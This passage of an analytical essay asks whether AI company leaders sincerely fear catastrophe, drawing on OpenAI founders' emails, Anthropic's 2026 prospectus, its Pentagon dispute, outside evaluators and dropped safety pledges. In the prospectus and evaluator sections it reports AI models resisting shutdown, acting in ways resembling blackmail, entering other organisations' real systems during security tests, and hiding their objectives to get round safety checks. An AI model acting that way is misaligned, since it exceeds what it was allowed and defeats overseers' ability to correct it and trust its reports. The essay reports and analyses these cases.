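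On other matters, the founders did tell the public something different from what they told one another. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce a funding commitment of $1 billion, because a figure near $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI announced $1 billion, but later said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that OpenAI should share less of its science as it came closer to building AI, although sharing everything was useful for recruiting in the meantime, and Musk agreed.

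So the founders' public statements about money and openness were partly tactical. None of the best-known emails shows a similar gap between what they said in public and in private about the danger of AI, although an email in which Altman mocked that danger would have helped Musk's lawyers. This is moderately good evidence that the founders' early fears were not only marketing.

The same emails are full of rivalry with DeepMind and Google. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a 2016 message in which Musk wrote, "Deepmind is causing me extreme mental stress," and added that it would be really bad news if DeepMind won. Altman told Musk that DeepMind seemed to be planning to "go to war" over staff, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. By late 2018, Musk was writing that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately to matter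 beside Google.

In the published emails, these men mostly feared that the wrong person would control AI. The statement they later signed or endorsed was about extinction, and many of its supporters had in mind an AI that nobody controls. Someone afraid of Google winning has a reason to build faster, while someone afraid that any such AI might escape has a reason to slow everyone down. But a lawsuit over the control of OpenAI would naturally bring out emails about control, so the founders may have worried about escape more often than these exhibits suggest.

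### The struggle of 2017

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed, and began to negotiate over a for-profit company. Musk wanted to run it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI better than humans at most work). They added that he had said he didn't want such control but had shown in the negotiation that it was "extremely important" to him, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They noted his worry that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, and said it would be a bad idea to let Musk become a dictator instead.

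In the same message they asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive, and whether AGI was his main motivation. Evidently even colleagues who saw him every day couldn't tell what motivated him. Musk called the email the final straw and told them either to do something on their own or to carry on as a non-profit.

OpenAI later recalled, in *The truth Elon left out*, that Musk said he deserved majority ownership, wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars, and needed full control because he had been burned before by not having it. It also recalled him talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published this during a lawsuit against him, so it had reason to choose the details that made him look worst. In Musk's version, he was defending a charity against colleagues who wanted to get rich from it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, finds Altman's account of the break more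 accurate than Musk's, though he considers Altman unreliable on other subjects.

Brockman's private journal is harder to dismiss as a performance, since he presumably wrote it for himself. "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," he wrote in 2017, according to 3DTested's *OpenAI cofounder's journal seemingly outlines plot with Altman to oust Musk*. In the same notes he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Musk's side read the journal as a plan to take a charity away from its main donor for money. OpenAI replied that Musk had quoted it selectively and left out his own demands for control, which were a good reason to want to get away from him.

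Both readings could be right, because a man can want to keep the world's most powerful technology away from one erratic billionaire and also want to become a billionaire himself. These notes are good evidence of ambition, but they aren't evidence for or against a fear of extinction.

The founders' quarrel fits self-serving belief fairly well. Musk thought Hassabis couldn't be trusted with AGI, Brockman and Sutskever thought the same of Musk, and each of them favoured an arrangement that gave control of AGI to himself or his friends. They seem to have been sincere. Their failure to agree on who should control one small non-profit with a shared mission is a problem for the coordination explanation, but it also makes their distrust of rival companies look genuine.

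### Page Hedley's plan

Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as an adviser in 2017. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies to avert an arms race. *The New Yorker* reported in April 2026 that, by Hedley's account, Brockman couldn't see how such a coalition would help OpenAI beat its competitors and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

The magazine also reported that Brockman had an idea that staff came to call the "countries plan". OpenAI would enrich itself by playing China, Russia and other powers against one another, perhaps in a bidding war. Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* gives Hedley's summary of the reasoning: it had worked for nuclear weapons, so why not for AI? Hedley said the others did not dispute his premise that AI might be one of the most destructive technologies ever.

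If Hedley is right, this is the closest thing in the private record to the marketing explanation, with governments as the customers and the danger as their reason to pay. But unlike the cynics in that explanation, the people planning it would have believed in the danger themselves. Brockman would have taken the risk seriously and also seen a business in it, so he wouldn't fit the coordination explanation, in which leaders are simply frightened, either.

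OpenAI called this description of the discussions "ridiculous", while other former employees supported it, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan*. The discussions can also be read more kindly. OpenAI was then a non-profit with far less money than Google, and anyone who thought it was the more responsible of the two would reasonably ask how it could afford to compete. People also suggest bad ideas in meetings, and OpenAI dropped this one. Hedley was recalling remarks from nine years earlier, and he has since campaigned against OpenAI's conversion to a more ordinary business.

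Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who wrote the article, didn't rely on him alone. They spoke with more than a hundred people and used records from the time, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Tech Brew reports that their material included secret memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes by Amodei. These documents are valuable but far from neutral, because both men left OpenAI and founded competitors. I trust the reported discussion of a bidding war more than any single motive attributed to Brockman for suggesting it.

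Like the tobacco papers, many of these messages became public only through litigation, but the selection is much narrower. If one email in 500 sounded greedy, a company whose leaders exchanged 50,000 emails would have produced a hundred greedy ones, and an opposing lawyer needs perhaps a dozen. Noble emails were useful in court too, because Musk had to show that OpenAI had once had a charitable mission, and OpenAI wanted to show that it still did. The exhibits show that fear, rivalry and ambition were all present, but not in what proportions.

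### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) reproduces in full the prospectus's sentence about extinction, which begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if companies develop or run it without appropriate safeguards, particularly if people misuse or weaponise it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy.

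Read literally, the sentence means only that some people have worried that Anthropic's technology might kill everyone, though headlines took it as an admission that the technology might do so. Hubinger's public estimate is enough to make the sentence true, whatever Amodei and his board believe. To prove it false, an investor would have to show that nobody at Anthropic had ever raised the concern.

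The statements about things that have already happened are more informative, because investors could prove them wrong:

- AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down. Four of its models also got into other organisations' real systems during security tests, as Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.
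- Its models write "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including research on safety. Nolan quotes a warning that misaligned models could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later ones.
- The models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Anthropic may therefore become less able to measure how safe they are.

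Anthropic also warned that no single insurer could cover the harm from an AI catastrophe, and that the whole insurance industry might not be able to either. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company as saying that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

Such statements carry some legal weight. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue over a material falsehood, or over an omission that makes the document misleading. Regulators have also punished companies for describing a real problem as a possible one. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million for telling investors that someone might misuse its users' data when it already knew that someone had. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission can review a prospectus and ask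 for changes before any shares are sold, but the agency doesn't vouch for it. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard notice that the Commission has neither approved the shares nor judged the document's accuracy.

### Why a lawyer would mention extinction

The State of AI argues that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence until it had to make its statements under liability. The contrast is real but overstated, because a company can lose a lawsuit for leaving out a risk that comes true, though it will almost never lose one for including a risk that doesn't.

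Suppose that leaving out a risk would create a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a $5 billion lawsuit:

expected cost of leaving it out = 0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million

Including a paragraph of legal warnings costs a company far less than a shareholder lawsuit, provided the warnings don't scare buyers away. Even a company that didn't fear AI would therefore include them. Warnings that mention extinction also cover smaller disasters, after which shareholders could still sue.

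Amodei had publicly put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent, which made the paragraph even harder to leave out of the prospectus. The prospectus therefore doesn't independently confirm his public warnings, because those warnings helped make it necessary. Lansing thinks the prospectus also limited what Amodei could say in public, since he could hardly have denied Coxon's concerns in September when a draft confirming them was already on file. That could explain why he didn't contradict Coxon, but not why he called for a slowdown, which no securities lawyer would have required.

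Readers also can't infer much about fear from the length of the section. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risk factors. Mills reports that Anthropic's ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. But the risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that isn't expected to cause a catastrophe, ran to 50,400. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems such as losing key staff, running short of computing power and depending on a few large customers. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share offerings, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

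Still, the law doesn't determine how far a company goes in describing its risks. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, devoted only 38 pages of its own prospectus to risk factors, by Ortutay's count, although Musk has put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 percent. Mills writes that Anthropic is the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. Anthropic deserves a little credit for candour, and SpaceX looks less frank with investors than Musk is with the public.

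### Regulation, pacing and political backlash

Anthropic told investors that it had pushed for rules that could increase its costs, limit its products or "slow our growth relative to competitors", and that it would probably continue. This is some evidence against regulatory capture, since a company trying to burden its rivals would expect to grow faster than they do. The evidence is limited, though, because the statement is a risk factor, and risk factors list only what might go wrong. If Anthropic's lawyers also expected the rules to keep out newcomers, they had no reason to say so there.

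The passages on politics are somewhat better evidence. Anthropic wrote that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, lists the consequences Anthropic had in mind, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment over government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic also told investors that regulators had used its disclosures to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent competitors. Some of this had already happened by October. A company that keeps giving a warning after telling shareholders that it is losing money by doing so probably isn't seeking only short-term advantage, though it might still hope that the next administration will be friendlier.

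According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic makes clear that it will admit embedded evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Mowshowitz also reads its core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. In the same filing, Anthropic asks for industry-wide standards on using AI this way, so that AI's abilities don't outrun safety work.

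Anthropic thus told investors that it must do what it wants the government to restrain. Altman wrote nearly the same thing to Musk in 2015. A company caught in a coordination failure would write this, but so would one that simply wanted to win and needed a respectable reason. Investors were unlikely to object to either motive. The document can show that Anthropic gave its shareholders the same condition for slowing down that it gives in public, but not whether it would slow down if that condition were met.

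### A quieter voice

Six weeks before the prospectus appeared, Amodei had written that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within a year. The founders' letter to investors is much gentler. Ortutay quotes its remark that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", which also applies to other technologies, such as electricity.

Reporters found the prospectus astonishing compared with other prospectuses, but Mowshowitz found it tame compared with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. He complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats making AI do what people intend as mostly an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

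If he is right, the power version of the marketing explanation is doubtful. Under that theory, talk of extinction should impress investors in particular, and a company that believed it would have shown them Amodei's most frightening paragraphs. The founders seem to have expected investors to want reassurance instead. A reputation for caution could still have helped the sale, and Ortutay suggests that Anthropic's main selling point is the combination of AI's enormous risk and potential.

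The softer tone has two possible causes. Amodei may exaggerate in his essays and have become more measured when a false statement could land him in court. Or he may believe everything in the essays, and his lawyers and bankers, whose job was to sell shares, softened the wording. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question in September of how the lawyers would handle a risk factor as strange as the end of civilisation. They treated it much like any other, attributing it to people who are concerned. That makes the second cause seem more likely to me, since exaggeration in the essays wouldn't explain why the company's accounts of blackmail and concealment by its own models are so specific.

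A publicly traded company has to update its risk factors in regular reports, so readers will be able to check whether Anthropic's wording changes when its models do something new. If OpenAI goes public, its first prospectus will be worth comparing with Altman's emails, his Senate testimony and his reassuring 2024 essay.

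## What the companies have given up and what they have kept

If the leaders of AI companies fear a catastrophe, their companies' actions should reflect that fear, not just their emails and filings. The companies should sometimes accept losing customers, time or control over what outsiders publish about them. Several have done so, but they have also dropped or weakened promises that would have slowed them down.

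### When a sacrifice is informative

In a 1973 article on job markets, the economist Michael Spence showed that a degree can tell employers something about a candidate even if the courses taught him nothing, provided that weaker candidates would find it too much trouble to earn. The same reasoning applies to safety measures. Suppose a measure costs a company C and brings it a private benefit B, such as easier recruitment or a better reputation. A sincere company also values the added safety at V. An insincere company adopts the measure only if B is greater than C, and a sincere one adopts it if B + V is greater than C. The measure therefore separates them only when:

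B < C < B + V

Outsiders rarely know B, the private benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a measure costs $100 million, that a sincere company values the added safety at $80 million, and that B is equally likely to be any amount from zero to some maximum. An insincere company then adopts the measure if B exceeds $100 million, and a sincere one if B exceeds $20 million. The last column shows what an observer who started at even odds on a company's sincerity should conclude if it adopts the measure.

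| Largest possible benefit | Insincere companies that act | Sincere companies that act | Chance that a company that acts is sincere |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $110 million | 9% | 82% | 90% |
| $200 million | 50% | 90% | 64% |
| $400 million | 75% | 95% | 56% |

The measure costs $100 million in every row, but it reveals much less when the company might gain a lot from it.

In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. In the same essay he described how responsible practices win recruits, and sometimes customers and press coverage. Both claims may be true, but the better his "race to the top" works, the less one can infer about a company from its responsible practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a short-term cost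 and sometimes doesn't, and that events sometimes leave it no choice. So each sacrifice needs to be examined separately.

### The Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms allowed a good deal of national security work but banned using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered his officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that term, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

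President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

Anthropic could easily afford to lose a $200 million contract. The declaration put much more at risk, because it also affected companies that work for the Pentagon. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Nolan reports that the prospectus warned the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection. Officials had threatened to make the declaration before the deadline, so Anthropic knew that refusing might be expensive.

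The refusal also benefited Anthropic. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend, and many people who had never used it heard that the company had stood up to the government. But Anthropic could hardly have counted on this when it refused.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it preserved similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but he later admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI revised the wording. Google had made a comparable sacrifice in 2018. After staff protested, it let a contract to analyse drone footage lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

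Anthropic has had mixed results in court. Hegseth had used two laws against it, and on 27 August a federal judge in California set aside the designation under one of them. Nolan reports that the judge found the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law concerned only what the company did. By training each new version of Claude, Anthropic could change how the Pentagon's software behaved. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at sabotage and deceit, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

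On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

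The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The California judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The appeals court agreed that the law protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but decided that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. If the appeals court is right, the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's position on weapons and surveillance, so it is not an example of a company being harmed by its warnings of catastrophe.

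In either case, the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to lose business over a principle. It is much weaker evidence that Amodei fears extinction, because neither limit required the company to build less capable models or delay building new ones.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Amodei's September promise on evaluators related more closely to his warnings. He said they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish their findings without its editorial control, according to Nolan's *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, had begun work. SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture are also evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal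 AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR sent six people, who received desks and company equipment, and that Anthropic could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

The arrangement produced its first large report three weeks later, on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable aim, but a company protecting its trade secrets would have removed the same information.

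METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings, so readers at least know that evidence is missing. This is a real concession by Anthropic, but it gives evaluators less freedom than Amodei's promise suggested.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially, which answers part of the objection. But METR works only by invitation, without the legal authority of a bank supervisor.

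Even so, METR's involvement has already made Anthropic look harder for its own mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

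Anthropic's rivals have also accepted some outside scrutiny. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*). Even Meta took part, so joining such a study is weak evidence that a company's leader fears extinction. Giving outsiders permanent access is more demanding, and Anthropic committed to it before knowing whether the others would follow.

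### What METR found

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its own models. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, those that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safety filter, which it had not noticed at the time. A company that wanted only to look careful might have left out the gap.

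METR staff reviewed the section on misalignment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

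The review was limited because METR worked only from the internal version of the report, before its staff had employee-like access, and because Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic did neither, although a veto might have embarrassed the company more than the criticism did.

METR had made a similar complaint earlier in the year. Anthropic's February report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR reviewed the risk again in November with much better access. It agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section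 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

These reviews suggest that Anthropic has been more confident about its safety work than its evidence allows, though they don't accuse it of lying. If today's models are safe mostly because they are weak, that safety will disappear as they improve. That supports Amodei's case for slowing down, but also makes it harder for him to justify releasing stronger models in the meantime.

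### Delayed and withheld models

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became a household name. Anthropic did not release Claude to the public until March 2023. The delay may be the most expensive thing Anthropic has done for safety, but nobody knew how popular chatbots would be, so the company probably expected to lose far less than it did.

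Google was also holding back a chatbot in 2022, and its executives told staff that mistakes could damage the company's reputation. DeepMind, then a separate part of the same group, had built a chatbot called Sparrow and never released it. This caution may have been sincere, but Google also had a very profitable search engine to protect.

After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic paused some of its training and moved teams onto security work until they met set criteria. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some releases, paused some training or offered models to selected partners first, but that neither was stopping. Any well-run company might pause after such a failure, if only to avoid lawsuits. Anthropic's later six-week training delay is harder to explain that way, because if Anthropic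 led its rivals by three months, the delay used up half its lead.

Companies have nevertheless kept releasing new models since Amodei's September essay, with little outward sign of slowing down. The testing firm Artificial Analysis described Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, as the company's fourth model in seven weeks, although Hassabis had endorsed the call to slow down. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the same month. The number of releases is a crude measure of speed, however, since some models are small and developers may have begun training others before September.

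### Promises kept, changed and broken

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years. The promise did not cover computing power that OpenAI secured later.

The difference is large for a company that grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity at the time and 1,000 a few years later. If the team could use 20 units throughout, its share would fall from 20 percent to 2 percent. If OpenAI instead meant to spread the 20 units over four years, the team would get 5 a year, or half a percent of the later total.

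OpenAI seems not to have delivered even the modest version. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. *The New Yorker* later cited estimates from people who had worked on or with the team that it received 1 to 2 percent. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI has continued safety research elsewhere in the company, but there seems to be no public accounting of the 20 percent.

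The other companies' records are uneven too:

| Company | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Not to build AI for weapons (2018) | Dropped the promise in 2025 |
| Google | To publish safety reports on significant new models (2023) | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, about three weeks before its first safety report |
| xAI | To publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Published a draft on time, and the final version that August |
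| Anthropic | To pause if its safeguards fell behind its models (2023) | Replaced the promise in 2026 |
| Anthropic | To admit embedded evaluators (2026) | Admitted them within five weeks, but kept a right to redact |

Anthropic's promise to pause mattered most because it was the one most likely to stop a frontier company from building. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of AI capability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.0 replaced this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's main reason was that frontier developers had failed to coordinate. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping Anthropic's model training wouldn't help anyone.

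*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the change, argues that these policies were never meant to depend on "commitments being ironclad". Companies would adopt safety practices voluntarily, and governments could then use them as a minimum for regulation. A policy can serve that sensible purpose even if the company later revises it. But Anthropic had also told the public what it would do if safety and speed conflicted. It dropped that promise when the conflict became more likely, citing pressure that already existed in 2023.

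The new policy came out on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. In one week, Anthropic abandoned a promise that might have slowed it down and risked a large loss to keep one about weapons and surveillance. Neither principle nor greed fully explains both decisions. They make more sense if Anthropic will give up revenue for its principles but is very reluctant to give up its place in the race.

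Anthropic has continued to revise its rules. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds since February for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Both changes may be justified, but a company that sets its own thresholds and decides when it has crossed them is in much the same position as DuPont when it judged the evidence against CFCs.

Safety policies at all three leading companies have also contained a way out if rivals are less careful:

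- Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the danger and press the US government to act.
- Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.
- OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

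These clauses turn the replacement argument into company policy. They have some logic, because a safeguard on one company's model does little good if an equally dangerous model is available without it. But if one company relaxes its safeguards, a second may follow, and a third can then cite both as justification. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, though OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

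### Computing commitments

The companies have also made promises to their suppliers that are much harder to break. Anthropic has $517 billion of agreements, and Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. The same month, Alphabet said it would invest $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, mostly in servers and data centres.

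Even a company that isn't racing needs computing power to serve its existing customers and do safety research. But the bills make a later slowdown more painful. Suppose a company expects sales of $80 billion a year and owes $50 billion of that for computing, which leaves $30 billion for staff, research and profit. If slowing down cut its sales by a quarter, it would still owe the $50 billion, and the amount left would fall by two thirds, to $10 billion.

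A worried leader who thinks he has to stay in the race would sign such contracts, and so would one who isn't worried, so the cancellation terms could reveal more than the totals. A company that really hoped for a coordinated slowdown would have a reason to pay extra for the right to postpone deliveries if one happened.

### Promises that depend on others

Anthropic let evaluators in, refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed its training without waiting for its rivals, but it has promised to slow down substantially only if they promise the same. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports the company's view that a useful pause would need several well-funded companies to agree on what would start and end it and who would supervise it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that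 governments in several countries would also have to accept the same limits at the same time, and that no treaty obliges them to.

A leader's promise to slow down if others do should hardly change anyone's opinion of him, because a trapped leader and an insincere one would both probably make it. The trapped leader would make it because he thinks slowing down is worthwhile only if others do it too, and the insincere leader because he doesn't expect to have to keep it. If the insincere leader thinks there is a 5 percent chance that rivals will verifiably slow down, and keeping his word would then cost $20 billion, the promise has an expected cost of $1 billion. If he plans to break his word, he faces only some embarrassment.

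OpenAI made an early promise of this kind in its 2018 charter, pledging to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building human-level AI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The charter leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is safety-conscious enough. Given what its founders thought of Google, and what its leaders and Anthropic's now think of each other, it is difficult to imagine OpenAI ever deciding that a rival qualified.

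Amodei wrote in November that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". I think he probably means it, but he would have to change his mind while running a company whose whole business depends on the belief that AI can be built safely.

A leader's efforts to bring the condition about are more revealing than the promise. He can say in advance what proof from rivals would satisfy him, help build the means of checking it, and accept a penalty for breaking his word. Anthropic has done some of this by admitting evaluators, who could one day verify a slowdown. The law Amodei has outlined would also bind his own company. He would be easier to believe if Anthropic published the exact terms on which it would slow down and let someone else decide when rivals had met them.

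### People who left and people who stayed

Some employees have been willing to give up their own money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. The agreements became public in May, and OpenAI said it would not enforce them, so he kept the shares. His refusal is still as informative as if he had lost them, because he expected to.

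Jacob Coxon's sacrifice is harder to value. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares. He said this meant he had nothing to gain from raising the company's valuation, so marketing is a very poor explanation for his warning. He still owns shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company just as harshly. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but worried about what the pressure would do in future, so his resignation is good evidence of his fear but not of misconduct by Anthropic.

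Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and kept his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger admitted the company doesn't yet have a plan for the danger. He and Coxon seem to hold much the same view of the risk, so staying doesn't show that a person is unworried. They disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

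Amodei's view that the risk depends on how people build AI is also a reason to stay, since if the worried people leave, those who remain will make the choices. Coxon described the same reasoning in his resignation posts, writing that Anthropic's people "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". After the resignation, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, regards this as a way to accept the diagnosis while keeping control of the company.

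The argument for staying is stronger for a chief executive than for most of his staff. Coxon was one researcher among many, and he influenced the public debate far more by leaving than he could have by staying. Amodei can delay a training run or turn down the Pentagon, which he couldn't do from outside. But his influence on the industry has grown enormously since he left OpenAI in 2020. He gained it by founding a competitor, so his example doesn't show what would happen if a leader left the industry altogether.

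Leaders can also give up money without resigning. Amodei wrote in January that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80 percent of their wealth, and Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. These facts make simple greed a less likely motive, though a founder who plans to give away his fortune still has a reason to increase it, and an executive without shares can still enjoy running the company.

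Someone who believes he must stay to have influence can excuse almost anything his company does, because there is always another decision to influence. A chief executive could guard against this by telling his board, or the public, which actions by the company would make him resign.
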